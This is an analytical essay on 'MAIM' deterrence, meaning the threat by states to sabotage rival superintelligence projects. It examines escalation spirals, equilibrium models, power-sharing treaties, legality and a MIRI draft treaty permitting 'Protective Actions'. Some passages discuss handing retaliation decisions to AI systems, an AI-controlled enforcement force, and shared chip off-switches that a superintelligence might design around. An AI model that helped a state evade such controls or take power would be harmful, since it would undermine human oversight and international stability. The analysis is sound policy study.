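Retaliation against Chinese AI alone would be a weak deterrent. Mueller compares a state losing the race to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. Washington would therefore have to threaten something China valued more than its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

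Hendrycks and Khoja cite this kind of threat as evidence that deterrence can work without exact red lines. If they are right, such a threat should also deter China from a destructive cyberattack on an American AI project. China could keep its sabotage small and deniable to avoid retaliation, but the sabotage would then be less likely to stop the project.

### The case that threats make war likelier

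Delaney's estimate concerns a single confrontation, whereas the objection Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised in March 2025 concerns what would happen over the years if two great powers permanently threatened each other's AI projects. Mazarr, who restates and extends their argument, says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. In his account, MAD kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, while MAIM makes striking first the rule, on evidence that is bound to be uncertain.

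The RAND critique describes two governments watching each other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity, and warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If false alarms are as common as the earlier calculation suggested, they would test this balance often.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how this kind of fear can reinforce itself in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he suspects the householder thinks this. Each man's only reason to fire is that the other may fire out of fear.

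A small model makes the steps clearer. Let *S* be what a state loses if its rival strikes first, and *F* the smaller amount it loses if it strikes first itself. If it thinks its rival will strike with probability *p*, waiting costs it *pS* on average, so it does better to strike when

*p* > *F*/*S*

Cautious governments differ in how likely an attack must seem before they strike first, and neither side knows the other's threshold. Suppose these thresholds are spread evenly between 8% and 58%, and each side believes there is a 10% chance that the other's leaders are reckless and will attack whatever happens.

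A 10% risk is already enough to make the most nervous cautious governments strike, namely those with thresholds between 8% and 10%. They make up 4% of the cautious ones. Both sides can work this out, so each raises its estimate of the danger to 13.6%, which is the original 10% plus 4% of the other 90%. The higher estimate would push more cautious governments into striking, which raises it again:

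| Round of reasoning | Chance each side gives to an attack |
|---|---|
| Start | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 6 | 100% |

This reasoning leads two governments that both prefer peace into war. But if striking first were slightly less useful, so that the thresholds ran from 12% to 62%, no cautious government would strike first over a 10% risk, and the estimate of that risk would never rise. Small changes in the advantage of striking first can therefore determine whether the governments go to war.

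### Do data centres create the same fear?

In a nuclear crisis, striking first helps because it destroys weapons that would otherwise hit the attacker. An attack on a data centre usually leaves the other side's weapons intact. If China wrecked an American AI project, the United States would still have the hackers and missiles to wreck a Chinese one. Striking first would do little to protect China's own project, so mutual sabotage by itself should not set off Schelling's spiral.

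The danger the RAND critics describe comes mainly from the shift in power that a finished project would bring. The prospect of such a shift gives a government a motive for preventive war, and a government acting on that motive usually has somewhat more time to think than Schelling's householder.

Reciprocal fear could still return if AI systems in the data centres came to run each country's cyberattacks and cyberdefences, because destroying the data centres would then also disarm the enemy. A missile strike on a data centre could also bring nuclear forces into the crisis. Fearon, writing for Perry World House, thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even with advanced AI, and sees more danger in mutual fear during an intense crisis or early in a war. He also expects a calming effect, since a government that suspects hackers have penetrated its military systems will be less confident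 that it can carry out any complicated attack.

Mueller, though one of the RAND critics, is sceptical of accidental war in general. He considers the historical evidence against it strong, and notes that leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks. Misread intelligence can bring a government close to fighting, but its leaders still have to decide to fight.

A scare in the spring of 2026 showed how far a mistake can go before it is discovered. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a language model, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the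 ship. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

Biddle's title probably overstates the danger, since stopping a ship need not have led to war. The affair also did not involve sabotaging AI. But American forces were ready to act against a nuclear power's ship on the basis of one false report, even though nobody then thought that a few weeks' delay could end American independence. If officials did fear that, they would be under more pressure to skip the final check.

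### Is there a stable equilibrium?

Another criticism is that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change if it knew the other's. A leader can race for superintelligence or hold back, and a follower can sabotage the leader's project or leave it alone. If the leader races, the follower prefers sabotage. If sabotage is certain to follow a race, the leader prefers to hold back. But then the follower has no reason to attack, and if the leader expects no attack, it wants to race again.

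Whether this cycle ends depends on whether the follower can detect a race and respond in time. If it can, the leader knows that racing will bring sabotage, so it holds back and the follower never has to attack. This is the stable equilibrium that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

If the leader can race secretly, the follower has to guess whether it is racing. Each side then has to be somewhat unpredictable, because the other would exploit any fixed choice. By the earlier rule for acting on alarms, a follower whose sabotage always works has no preference between attacking and waiting when the probability of a secret race equals its loss from carrying out sabotage divided by its loss from a breakout.

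With a sabotage cost of 20 and a loss of 100, the chance of a secret race in equilibrium is 20%. If fear of retaliation raises the cost of sabotage to 60, that chance rises to 60%. A threat that is frightening to carry out therefore restrains the leader less, even if the sabotage would certainly succeed.

The follower's behaviour depends on what the leader stands to gain and lose. Let *G* be the leader's gain from a successful race, *D* its loss if the follower sabotages it while it is racing, and *d* its loss if the follower mistakenly sabotages it while it is holding back. The leader has no preference between racing and holding back when the probability of sabotage is

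*s* = *G* / (*G* + *D* − *d*)

If the gain is 100 and the two losses are 60 and 20, the follower has to attack about 71% of the time to deter a race. These numbers are only illustrative, but at that rate sabotage would be frequent, and much of it would hit projects that were not racing. If an innocent project would suffer as much as a guilty one, only sabotage that was certain to happen could deter a race. Sabotage would also have to be nearly certain if the leader saw the prize as practically unlimited.

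MAIM could still be stable despite this criticism, but the criticism is a serious problem for a version that relies on espionage alone. Until rivals can verify each other's restraint, a state that holds back may be attacked anyway, so it has less reason to hold back.

The RAND critics, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so the threat may give it no reason to stop. This would be a strong objection to a threat against all advanced AI, but MAIM's red line is narrower. A state that avoids a recursion can keep the rest of its AI industry, so the threat gives it a reason to comply, provided that its rivals leave that industry alone.

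### How well do the defences hold up?

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made nuclear deterrence work: there was a clear red line, states could see an attack coming, they could tell who had launched it, their retaliatory forces would survive, retaliation would succeed, governments could keep control of the weapons, and everyone understood the situation. They think MAIM lacks a clear red line, good visibility, reliable attribution and a shared understanding, and may lack the other three.

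Some of these gaps matter more than others. MAIM was never meant to rest on retaliation, so it matters less whether retaliatory forces survive. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that unclear attribution doesn't weaken the threat to a project. They may be right, but it matters a great deal for what happens after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's methods. Russia, for example, might sabotage an American project and leave Washington to blame China.

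Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge that MAIM makes war more likely by arguing that the race itself is the danger, and that if rational states take no cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable". But a declared threat could make it harder to do nothing. In 1964, American officials could study an attack, decide against it and lose little by holding back, because they had not publicly promised to strike. If they had published a red line and an escalation ladder, they would have had to choose between attacking and looking weak when China conducted its test.

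Known escalation ladders are a better answer. In the model of reciprocal fear, a ladder would help if it persuaded each side that the other would start with small steps. The initial 10% risk of a sudden, serious attack might then fall below every cautious government's threshold, in which case the spiral would not begin. A ladder would also give the target several chances to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

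An escalation ladder works less well when time is short. A state that believed a rival would complete a recursion within months might skip the early steps, and the rival would have reason to expect this. The attackers of Iran's nuclear programme took more than a decade to move from covert sabotage to open bombing, and they never risked nuclear retaliation. In a confrontation over a recursion, China and the United States would have neither that much time nor that safety from retaliation.

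Hendrycks and Khoja claim that sabotage is self-defence against a bid for dominance. That claim might justify an attack, but it would not make retaliation less likely. It could help prevent escalation only if both governments accepted it before a crisis, perhaps as part of an agreement on which kinds of AI research they would treat as a bid for dominance.

The objections that sabotage might itself be deterred and that governments would have to act on poor evidence therefore both remain, and reducing one problem tends to worsen the other. If fear of retaliation makes states very reluctant to attack, the standoff is less likely to cause a war, but a leader has less to fear from attempting a breakout. Willingness to attack quickly makes the threat more believable but mistakes more dangerous. Better verification would ease this tradeoff, because a state could be slow to act on rumours and still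 act firmly on proof.

### How likely is a preventive war?

Scholars disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict over AI is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that make such attacks more or less likely. Burdette, Mueller and two others were blunter in a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, arguing that AI will probably not cause one.

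The two camps are not always talking about the same event. Mueller counts cyberattacks, covert sabotage and assassinations, as well as missile strikes, as preventive attacks. A forecaster could expect a lot of hacking and still think war very unlikely. Delaney's figures imply a 42% chance that China would carry out effective sabotage if the United States moved towards superintelligence, but they do not include a probability of war.

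Mueller's optimism about avoiding war is based largely on history. Rival states have always had reasons to hate and fear one another, yet wars between them are rare, particularly since 1945. He sees no obvious reason for deterrence to fail more often in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. He is less confident about small, deniable attacks, which seem to carry milder consequences for the attacker and could escalate.

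Much therefore depends on what leaders expect superintelligence to do. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the RAND research by Burdette and his colleagues, said that fully informing policymakers about powerful AI could make a preventive attack more likely, but that leaving them uninformed is hard to defend. Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to oversell AI's military potential to an insecure rival. MAIM, however, depends on governments taking the danger of superintelligence seriously, because otherwise they will not threaten sabotage.

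According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but leaders might also hesitate to take great risks while the size and timing of the danger remain unclear. So far they seem to have hesitated, since neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have attacked the other's AI projects. They would be much less likely to hesitate once a recursion had visibly begun, because those who had been waiting for clearer evidence would then have it.

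## Could the threat hold a power-sharing agreement together?

The threat of sabotage could help hold states to a promise not to build superintelligence, but it would do much less to make a state hand over a share of it. Most power-sharing agreements would contain both kinds of promise. The threat's value therefore depends on what the parties have promised and on how much a state would lose if it cheated and its rivals stopped it.

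Hendrycks and colleagues think an agreement would fail without a threat of force behind it. They object to a voluntary halt that begins once AI systems show dangerous abilities, such as hacking, because armed forces want those abilities. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and so would continue itself. Hendrycks and Khoja describe escalation ladders, transparency and verification as "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". They add that deterrence could push reluctant states into arrangements that benefit everyone.

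An agreement would also make the threat safer. Much of the danger of MAIM comes from governments guessing whether a rival has crossed a line that the rival may never have accepted. If both sides had signed a list of forbidden activities and admitted inspectors, they could more easily understand warnings and clear up false alarms. A state that carried out sabotage could also cite its rival's violation of the agreement, which might make other governments more willing to tolerate the sabotage.

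### Growing in step

Forethought describes a scheme of this kind, in which two powers agree to grow in proportion, keeping the balance between them roughly as it was when they signed. If one grows too fast, or tries to grab a larger share of future resources, the other retaliates. Because each side responds to small breaches, neither has to rely entirely on a single promise.

The scheme has three conditions:

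1. Each side can see enough of the other's resources and strategic capabilities.
2. Growth stays balanced, so that no single breach can be decisive.
3. Both sides are patient enough to care about future cooperation.

Sabotage is better suited to this task than to stopping a breakout. An attack that sets a project back by three months could cancel a three-month lead, but it will not stop a determined state. The injured state could also retaliate more mildly, by ceasing to share information or building more data centres than the agreement allows until its partner returns to the limits.

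The patience condition can be put in figures. Suppose a breach gains a state *g* units once, and retaliation then costs it *l* units in every later year. Let δ be the weight it gives to next year's units compared with this year's. Cheating does not pay if

δ > *g* / (*g* + *l*)

With a gain of 10 units from cheating and a yearly loss of 2 from retaliation, δ has to exceed 83% to prevent cheating. A government that valued next year's units at 80% of this year's, perhaps because it expected to be out of office, would cheat. If the breach gave it a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could retaliate, so *l* would be zero and the government would cheat however patient it was, which is why Forethought's scheme cannot survive such a breach.

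A recursion could be such a breach, so the partners would have to ban recursions, or run one together slowly enough to stop it at any stage. Forethought also suggests that each side might deliberately leave the other able to disable its capabilities, much as the superpowers left themselves open to attack by limiting missile defences. A state would then need a much larger lead before a breakout made sense.

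Today's technology meets the visibility condition least well. Forethought compares its scheme to the SALT and START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals and monitored each other by satellite, and later with inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe one example of this monitoring. A treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by their neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because inspectors cannot yet measure a system and agree on whether it will prove dangerous. Nuclear arms control has also weakened, since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

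Small errors would also add up. In Forethought's example of a shared future, each side goes from 10 units of resources to 5,000, which takes about nine doublings. A state that secretly grew 10% more than its partner at each doubling would finish with about 2.4 times as much, though no single step would look alarming. Forethought worries that the arrangement could be too fragile, because it might be easy for a state to secretly amass the key technologies for a breakout.

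### How often would sabotage have to work?

The same example gives a rough idea of how strong the threat must be. The figures are an illustration, not a forecast. As before, a successful breakout is worth 10,000 units and keeping the deal is worth 5,000, and each side values resources on a logarithmic scale, so these score 4 and about 3.7. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage stops a breakout that would otherwise succeed, and *r* the number of units the cheater keeps if it fails. The attempt then has an expected score of 4(1 − *q*) + *q* log₁₀ *r*. Keeping the deal is better when

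*q* > 0.301 / (4 − log₁₀ *r*)

The table also shows the result for a government that values every unit equally.

| Units the cheater keeps if stopped | Chance of stopping it needed to deter (logarithmic scale) | Chance needed if every unit counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 50% |
| 100 | 15% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 56% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 67% |
| 5,000 | Certainty only breaks even | Certainty only breaks even |

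If a government fears large losses and failed cheating would ruin it, a small chance of failure is enough to deter it from cheating. A threat that would only restore the agreed share does not deter cheating, as the last row shows.

That is a serious problem for sabotage, which mostly delays projects. A state that lost some chips and a few months of work might soon be close to its old share and could try again. Its real *r* would include the value of the next attempt, which might be worth more than the deal. To deter it, the other parties would need a lasting penalty, such as a smaller share or a long ban on buying advanced chips. They would also have to avoid attacking states that kept the deal. If such a state still had a 10% chance of suffering the same loss through a mistaken attack, the required chance of stopping a real breakout would rise from 8% to 17% in the first row, and from 30%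 to 37% in the third.

Forethought suggests two ways advanced AI could make the penalty more reliable. A state could hand the decision to retaliate to an AI system that would carry it out even if the government was reluctant. This resembles "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterstrike if the leadership was dead, but an AI could match the response to the size of the breach. Alternatively, each state could install a system that would damage its own assets if it broke the agreement. The first approach would raise *q* by removing the partner's hesitation, while the second would lower *r* without anyone having to attack. Either would work only if the other side could check that the system did what its owner claimed, and an automatic system that misread the evidence could start a conflict.

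### What exactly have the parties promised?

States could share power over superintelligence by making one of three promises. They could promise not to build it, at least for now. They could promise to build it jointly and divide the proceeds. Or they could promise to leave open how it will be used until both sides have had time to think.

Sabotage is well suited to enforcing a promise not to build something, because an attacker can physically damage a forbidden project and so restore the situation the parties agreed on. Even if the threat failed to deter a rival, a state could still enforce the ban by itself if it could wreck each forbidden project as it appeared. In practice, the rival would learn from each attack, and any attack might lead to war.

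But a ban needs a stronger deterrent than a generous deal does. Suppose a ban left each side with 100 units because ordinary AI kept making both richer. The score for complying would be 2 instead of 3.7. Even if a failed breakout left the cheater with a single unit, sabotage would have to work more than half the time, compared with 8% of the time under an even split of 10,000 units. If the cheater also thought that one breakout in four would end with its AI out of control, again leaving it with one unit, sabotage would have to work only a third of the time. A ban would therefore be easier to keep for states that fear losing control, and for states that expect a large share of superintelligence once it is safe to build.

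Joint development offers states a share of the benefits, which reduces the temptation to cheat. Sabotage cannot provide that share, and *Superintelligence Strategy* does not rely on it to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the jointly supervised recursion to take place during a period of economic growth and détente, when leaders see more to gain from trade than from rivalry. That does not explain why a state that ended up with most of the benefits would keep sharing them.

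A promise to deliberate later is harder still to enforce. Forethought sees a case for making one because governments that sign early may regret terms they did not properly understand. It suggests that early deals could settle who owns future resources without settling what the owners may do with them. A first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. Forethought notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how much Antarctica's resources would be worth to them.

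Sabotage might stop a state that visibly began to do something irreversible too soon. It could not make anyone deliberate in good faith, because a government that had already decided could sit through years of talks while preparing to act. A fixed date for new negotiations might also set off a race. Forethought warns that both sides could try to be as strong as possible when the old terms expired, and that the agreement might unravel before then.

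### Stopping a project is easier than collecting a share

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which tries to keep someone from acting, from what he called "compellence", which tries to make someone act. A state can deter by announcing which actions it will punish and then waiting. The other side complies by doing nothing, and need not admit that the threat had any effect. A state that wants to compel usually has to set a deadline, begin to do harm, and continue until the other side gives way. It also has to say how much would be enough, and convince the other side that the harm would then stop.

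Keeping a promise to share requires someone to act. If the state that runs a joint project refuses to hand over its partner's half of the resources, sabotaging the project will not produce them and may destroy what the two states had agreed to share. A vote on how to use a superintelligence is no easier to recover, because it matters only if whoever controls the system carries out the decision.

Suppose the state in control offers its partner 1,000 of the 10,000 units instead of 5,000. The partner can wreck the system, which would leave both with the 10 units they started with. That would lower the partner's own score on the logarithmic scale from 3 to 1, so its threat to do so is hard to believe. The state in control might therefore be able to offer much less than 1,000.

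The partner could instead threaten actions that would only risk ruining the system, such as cyberattacks. By the same arithmetic, it would accept up to a 26% chance of losing everything beyond 10 units to get its full 5,000. The state in control would accept only about a 9% chance to keep 9,000. If the two sides competed by accepting greater and greater risks, the cheated partner could win, so compellence is not hopeless. But the partner would have to keep the danger going until the resources arrived, and might have to repeat the process to get the next payment.

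Negotiators could avoid some of this by letting each state hold its share from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues propose something similar for citizens. They worry that a government could later withhold wealth it had agreed to distribute, so they would give each person a key to a portion of the country's computing power that only that person could activate or lease out. The equivalent for states would be for each to keep its own chips on its own soil, with its own copy of any jointly built system. States would then only have to refrain from taking each other's shares, and threats are much better at deterring a state from seizing something than at making it hand over what it owes.

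Forethought's balanced growth works similarly, since neither power has to pay the other. However, every state with a large share would also have the means to attempt a breakout. A single joint project is easier to watch, but whoever controls the site has a great advantage over the other owners.

### Whose share would the threat protect?

Only a few states could credibly threaten to disable a leading AI project. The United States and China could, and Russia probably could. A threat of sabotage protects the states that can make it, so countries such as Brazil and Nigeria would have to rely on another state's threat.

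In Forethought's example, only two powers divide all 10,000 units. Forethought argues that such deals improve the prospects of everyone who signs and hurt nobody else. The argument is fair if one power would otherwise take everything. It is less convincing for countries that might have kept a share if neither power dominated, and that would now face both acting together.

Sharing more widely would also make the agreement harder to enforce. If ten states divided the 10,000 units equally, each would get 1,000, and a successful breakout would multiply a cheater's holdings by ten instead of two. If a failed breakout would leave the cheater with one unit, sabotage would need a 25% chance of success to deter it, up from 8%. Having more states watching would help. If each of the other nine had an independent 10% chance of stopping a breakout, their combined chance would be 61%, well above the required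 25%. But if only two of the nine had any means of sabotage, the combined chance would be 19%, too low to deter cheating. Even capable states might hold back, each hoping that another would take the risk.

The capable states could also cheat together. In the ten-way deal, two great powers that seized everything and split it would each have 5,000 units instead of 1,000. Neither would sabotage the other, and the remaining eight could not stop them. MAIM is designed to prevent one state from dominating all the others, and it offers no obvious protection against a partnership.

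An enforcer that belonged to no single state might do better. Forethought imagines the United States and China jointly creating a military force controlled by AI systems that are bound to uphold the agreement. The two countries could instruct it to defend weaker countries' shares too. Such a force has never been feasible, because every government would want to capture one strong enough to be useful. Forethought hopes that designing the AI systems jointly could make them resistant to tampering and easy to verify. Smaller countries would still depend on the two powers choosing to include them.

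### Would the threat be legal?

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. A missile strike on a data centre would clearly be a use of force. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that published an escalation ladder that included missile strikes could therefore break the Charter without launching one, unless it would have a lawful reason to strike.

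The lower steps are harder to classify. Spying and refusing to sell chips are not uses of force. Many international lawyers judge a cyberattack by whether its effects would be comparable to those of a physical attack. Destroying a data centre's cooling system might count as a use of force, while slowing down a training run probably would not, though it could still violate the target's sovereignty.

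A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project would most likely defend its action under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could consider the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an act of war. But governments are much more willing to excuse a strike against an imminent attack than one against a more distant threat. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. A laboratory in which AI systems design better AI systems is even further from an armed attack than a reactor that might produce material for a bomb.

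A power-sharing agreement could also be void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which invalidates any treaty procured by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. If China accepted inspections and a 30% share because the United States had threatened to bomb its data centres, Chinese lawyers could later argue that the treaty had never been valid. Under the Convention, a state keeps this objection even after complying with the treaty for years, so a party that had since become stronger could use it as an excuse to leave.

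This does not make every agreement between armed rivals void. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while each could destroy the other, and those treaties are generally regarded as valid. The legal problem arises when a state threatens force to obtain a signature. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they suggest that deterrence could pressure reluctant states into cooperating. Economic pressure is legally safer, because the states that drafted the Convention left it out of Article 52 and condemned it only in a separate declaration. Threatening to cut off a state's chip supply may therefore be less likely to invalidate a treaty than threatening to bomb its data centres.

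No court could enforce these rules against the United States or China, and both can veto Security Council action. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, although it accepts much of the text as customary law. The rules would mainly affect how other governments reacted to an attack and whether the target's leaders felt entitled to retaliate.

### A draft treaty that permits sabotage

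The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025 shows what such a threat might look like in legal form. The treaty is a promise not to build superintelligence, and its limits on training runs are backed by a clause on "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues note that such agreements often leave these threats unspoken, but they spell theirs out because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and because written rules might prevent abuse.

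A government accused of a violation would first have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand that the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

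Any member could also take Protective Actions on its own if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation has this aim, so the member would not need to prove intent. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. Its response would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not serve as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other members, including the target if it had signed, would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as an act of aggression or take reprisals.

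These terms answer several objections to MAIM because the treaty would define the red line, give the accused a chance to respond and specify how it could end the attack. They are weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because the Council acts only by consensus, even to approve an inspection. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese project, China could block the inspection and any finding against itself. The United States would then have to rely on its own spies and decide alone whether to attack, much as it would under MAIM without a treaty. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States could veto an unfavourable verdict.

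The promise not to take reprisals has a similar flaw. It would probably hold when the two great powers acted together against a small country. A nuclear power under attack would keep the promise only if it was willing to accept defeat, and its rival could not safely count on that. The promise might still have some value with allies and the public, who could see that the target had agreed to such attacks in advance.

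Leaving the treaty would not remove the threat. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while others removed or permanently disabled its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Sabotage could help enforce this demand, because destroying the equipment would achieve much the same result as handing it over. If the state later tried to build superintelligence, it would still face Protective Actions. The draft cites North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and faced United Nations sanctions after testing a bomb. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences did not stop North Korea.

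The draft bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and says that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emption. A state that signed has arguably consented to this reading. But the treaty would not bind countries that never signed, and members' duties under the Charter would override it if the two conflicted. The treaty would therefore not strengthen the legal case for attacking an outsider.

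The treaty would also give most of its members little say. They could suggest amendments, which the Council could ignore. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve every training run above the lower limit, wherever it took place. All members would have the right to use AI that the two leading powers considered safe, but the Council would keep control of anything more powerful. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign yet. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full agreement.

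### How far have the United States and China got?

The two governments have taken some early steps towards transparency but have not agreed to any limits. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up the incident channel and the dialogue, though the two sides described these in different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement on "super intelligence" and a Chinese government statement that kept the term "AI".

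Bessent set out American aims for the dialogue on 10 November, before a further meeting between Trump and Xi planned for Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models while they continued to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. In September, both leaders had rejected calls for a slowdown from within the American technology industry, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

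A working channel could still make sabotage less likely, because a government that saw something alarming could ask about it before acting. Much would depend on who staffed the channel and what happened after an alert. A week after Bessent spoke, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found neither detail in public statements. Shared testing methods might also help the two countries agree on what counts as a dangerous model, which they would need to do before writing a red line into a treaty.

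Export controls on chips are the strongest peaceful means of enforcement, but the talks have so far avoided them. Stanciuc reports that American negotiators kept them out of the September proposal. An agreement could use the controls as a lasting penalty for cheating, or relax them as a reward for compliance. But China already faces them without having broken any such agreement, so threatening to add more would deter it less than threatening to take away access it currently had.

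## Would the threat outlast the arrival of superintelligence?

The threat of sabotage would probably weaken just when a power-sharing agreement came to depend on it. Before superintelligence exists, the leading state has little to share, and its unfinished project is in buildings that rivals can reach. Once the system is finished, the state has to start keeping its promise to share, but the system may be better than any human at catching hackers, unmasking spies and designing missile defences.

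### Why the threat might expire

The owner of a finished model could copy it to more sites than an attacker could hit and use it to fix flaws in the owner's software. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argues in AI Frontiers that sabotage works only if a state uses it early, because once the lead is large enough "sufficiently smart AIs will already be trained".

How long the threat would last depends largely on how far ahead the leading state is. If the rival is close behind, it will have advanced AI for its attacks too, and the threat could last for years. The threat would end soonest against a state that was far ahead, which is also the state with the most to gain from breaking its promise to share power.

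The weaker side can see this coming. Patell and Guest model a leader that sincerely promises restraint but may change its mind once it has a decisive strategic advantage. Let *p* be the chance that it does, *V* what the rival would then lose, and *c* what the rival would lose by starting a preventive conflict now. The rival holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

If the rival would lose 20 from a conflict and 100 from a betrayal, a risk of betrayal above 20% is enough to make it attack, no matter how honest the leader's current government is.

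That model gives the rival no second chance. Suppose instead that sabotage would still have a probability *q* of stopping the betrayal after superintelligence arrived. The rival then holds back if *p*(1 − *q*) ≤ *c*/*V*, and with the same costs it can live with much more risk:

| Chance that sabotage would still work later | Highest risk of betrayal at which the rival waits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
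| 25% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 80% or more | Any |

The table somewhat overstates the benefit because it ignores the downsides of the later sabotage. Still, a lasting threat lets the weaker state wait and see, while a threat that both sides expect to lapse pressures it to act before then.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical from the Cold War. If the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, Washington would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces, and Moscow would have been tempted to attack first. Technology actually advanced slowly enough for each side to protect its means of retaliation. The essay predicts that AI-driven military research will move much faster.

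Even with a deadline, the weaker state might not attack. It would be risking war to stop a system whose powers nobody had yet seen, and its leaders might persuade themselves that the other side would keep its word. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about how far it has shifted the balance of power. The weaker one might miss its last chance to act, or think that chance had come years before it did.

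### Keeping both sides vulnerable

One remedy is for both states to agree to stay vulnerable, so that the threat lasts. This works only if a state would need longer to protect itself than its rival would need to notice, decide and attack. The agreement would then largely enforce itself, because either side could attack before the other's defenses were ready.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an understanding against fortification, which passes this test for buried data centres because they take years to dig in view of satellites. It does much worse for software, because an AI that repaired thousands of security flaws over a weekend would leave nothing to photograph. Delaney suggests that states which prefer MAIM to an American race could stop short of "cybersecurity level 5", a standard meant to keep out even the most capable states. But a superintelligence might make that level of security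 cheap and quick to reach, which would make a promise to stay below it very easy to break.

A joint off-switch could be built into the chips in a large data centre, so that the chips would stop working unless both states renewed their permission every few days. Either state could then halt the project by not renewing. The two states could also test the switch regularly, whereas nobody can rehearse a cyberattack on a rival's real network without seeming to begin one. If using the switch stopped both sides' systems, neither state would use it lightly.

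The switch would control only the chips that contained it. Patell and Guest, discussing a different kind of guarantee, note that a rival must be satisfied that the systems it knows about behave as promised and that there are no others. Checking for other systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. The owner of a superintelligence could also ask it to design chips without the switch, or to find a way around the existing one. As an economy came to rely more on the system, a partner could extract more by threatening to withhold permission.

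Forethought suggests that two states could keep each other exposed to sabotage. How long this would work depends on whether future technology favours attack or defence, which nobody knows. Data centres would probably stay vulnerable to physical attack for longer than to cyberattack, so the states could promise to keep their largest ones concentrated, above ground and outside any missile defence. Nuclear weapons might remain a threat the longest. Delaney thinks nuclear detonations could set American AI back by years, and that the United States probably could not intercept every weapon. But a state would hardly start a nuclear war because its rival withheld a promised share, so the nuclear threat would deter only the worst betrayals.

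### The treaty that kept the superpowers exposed

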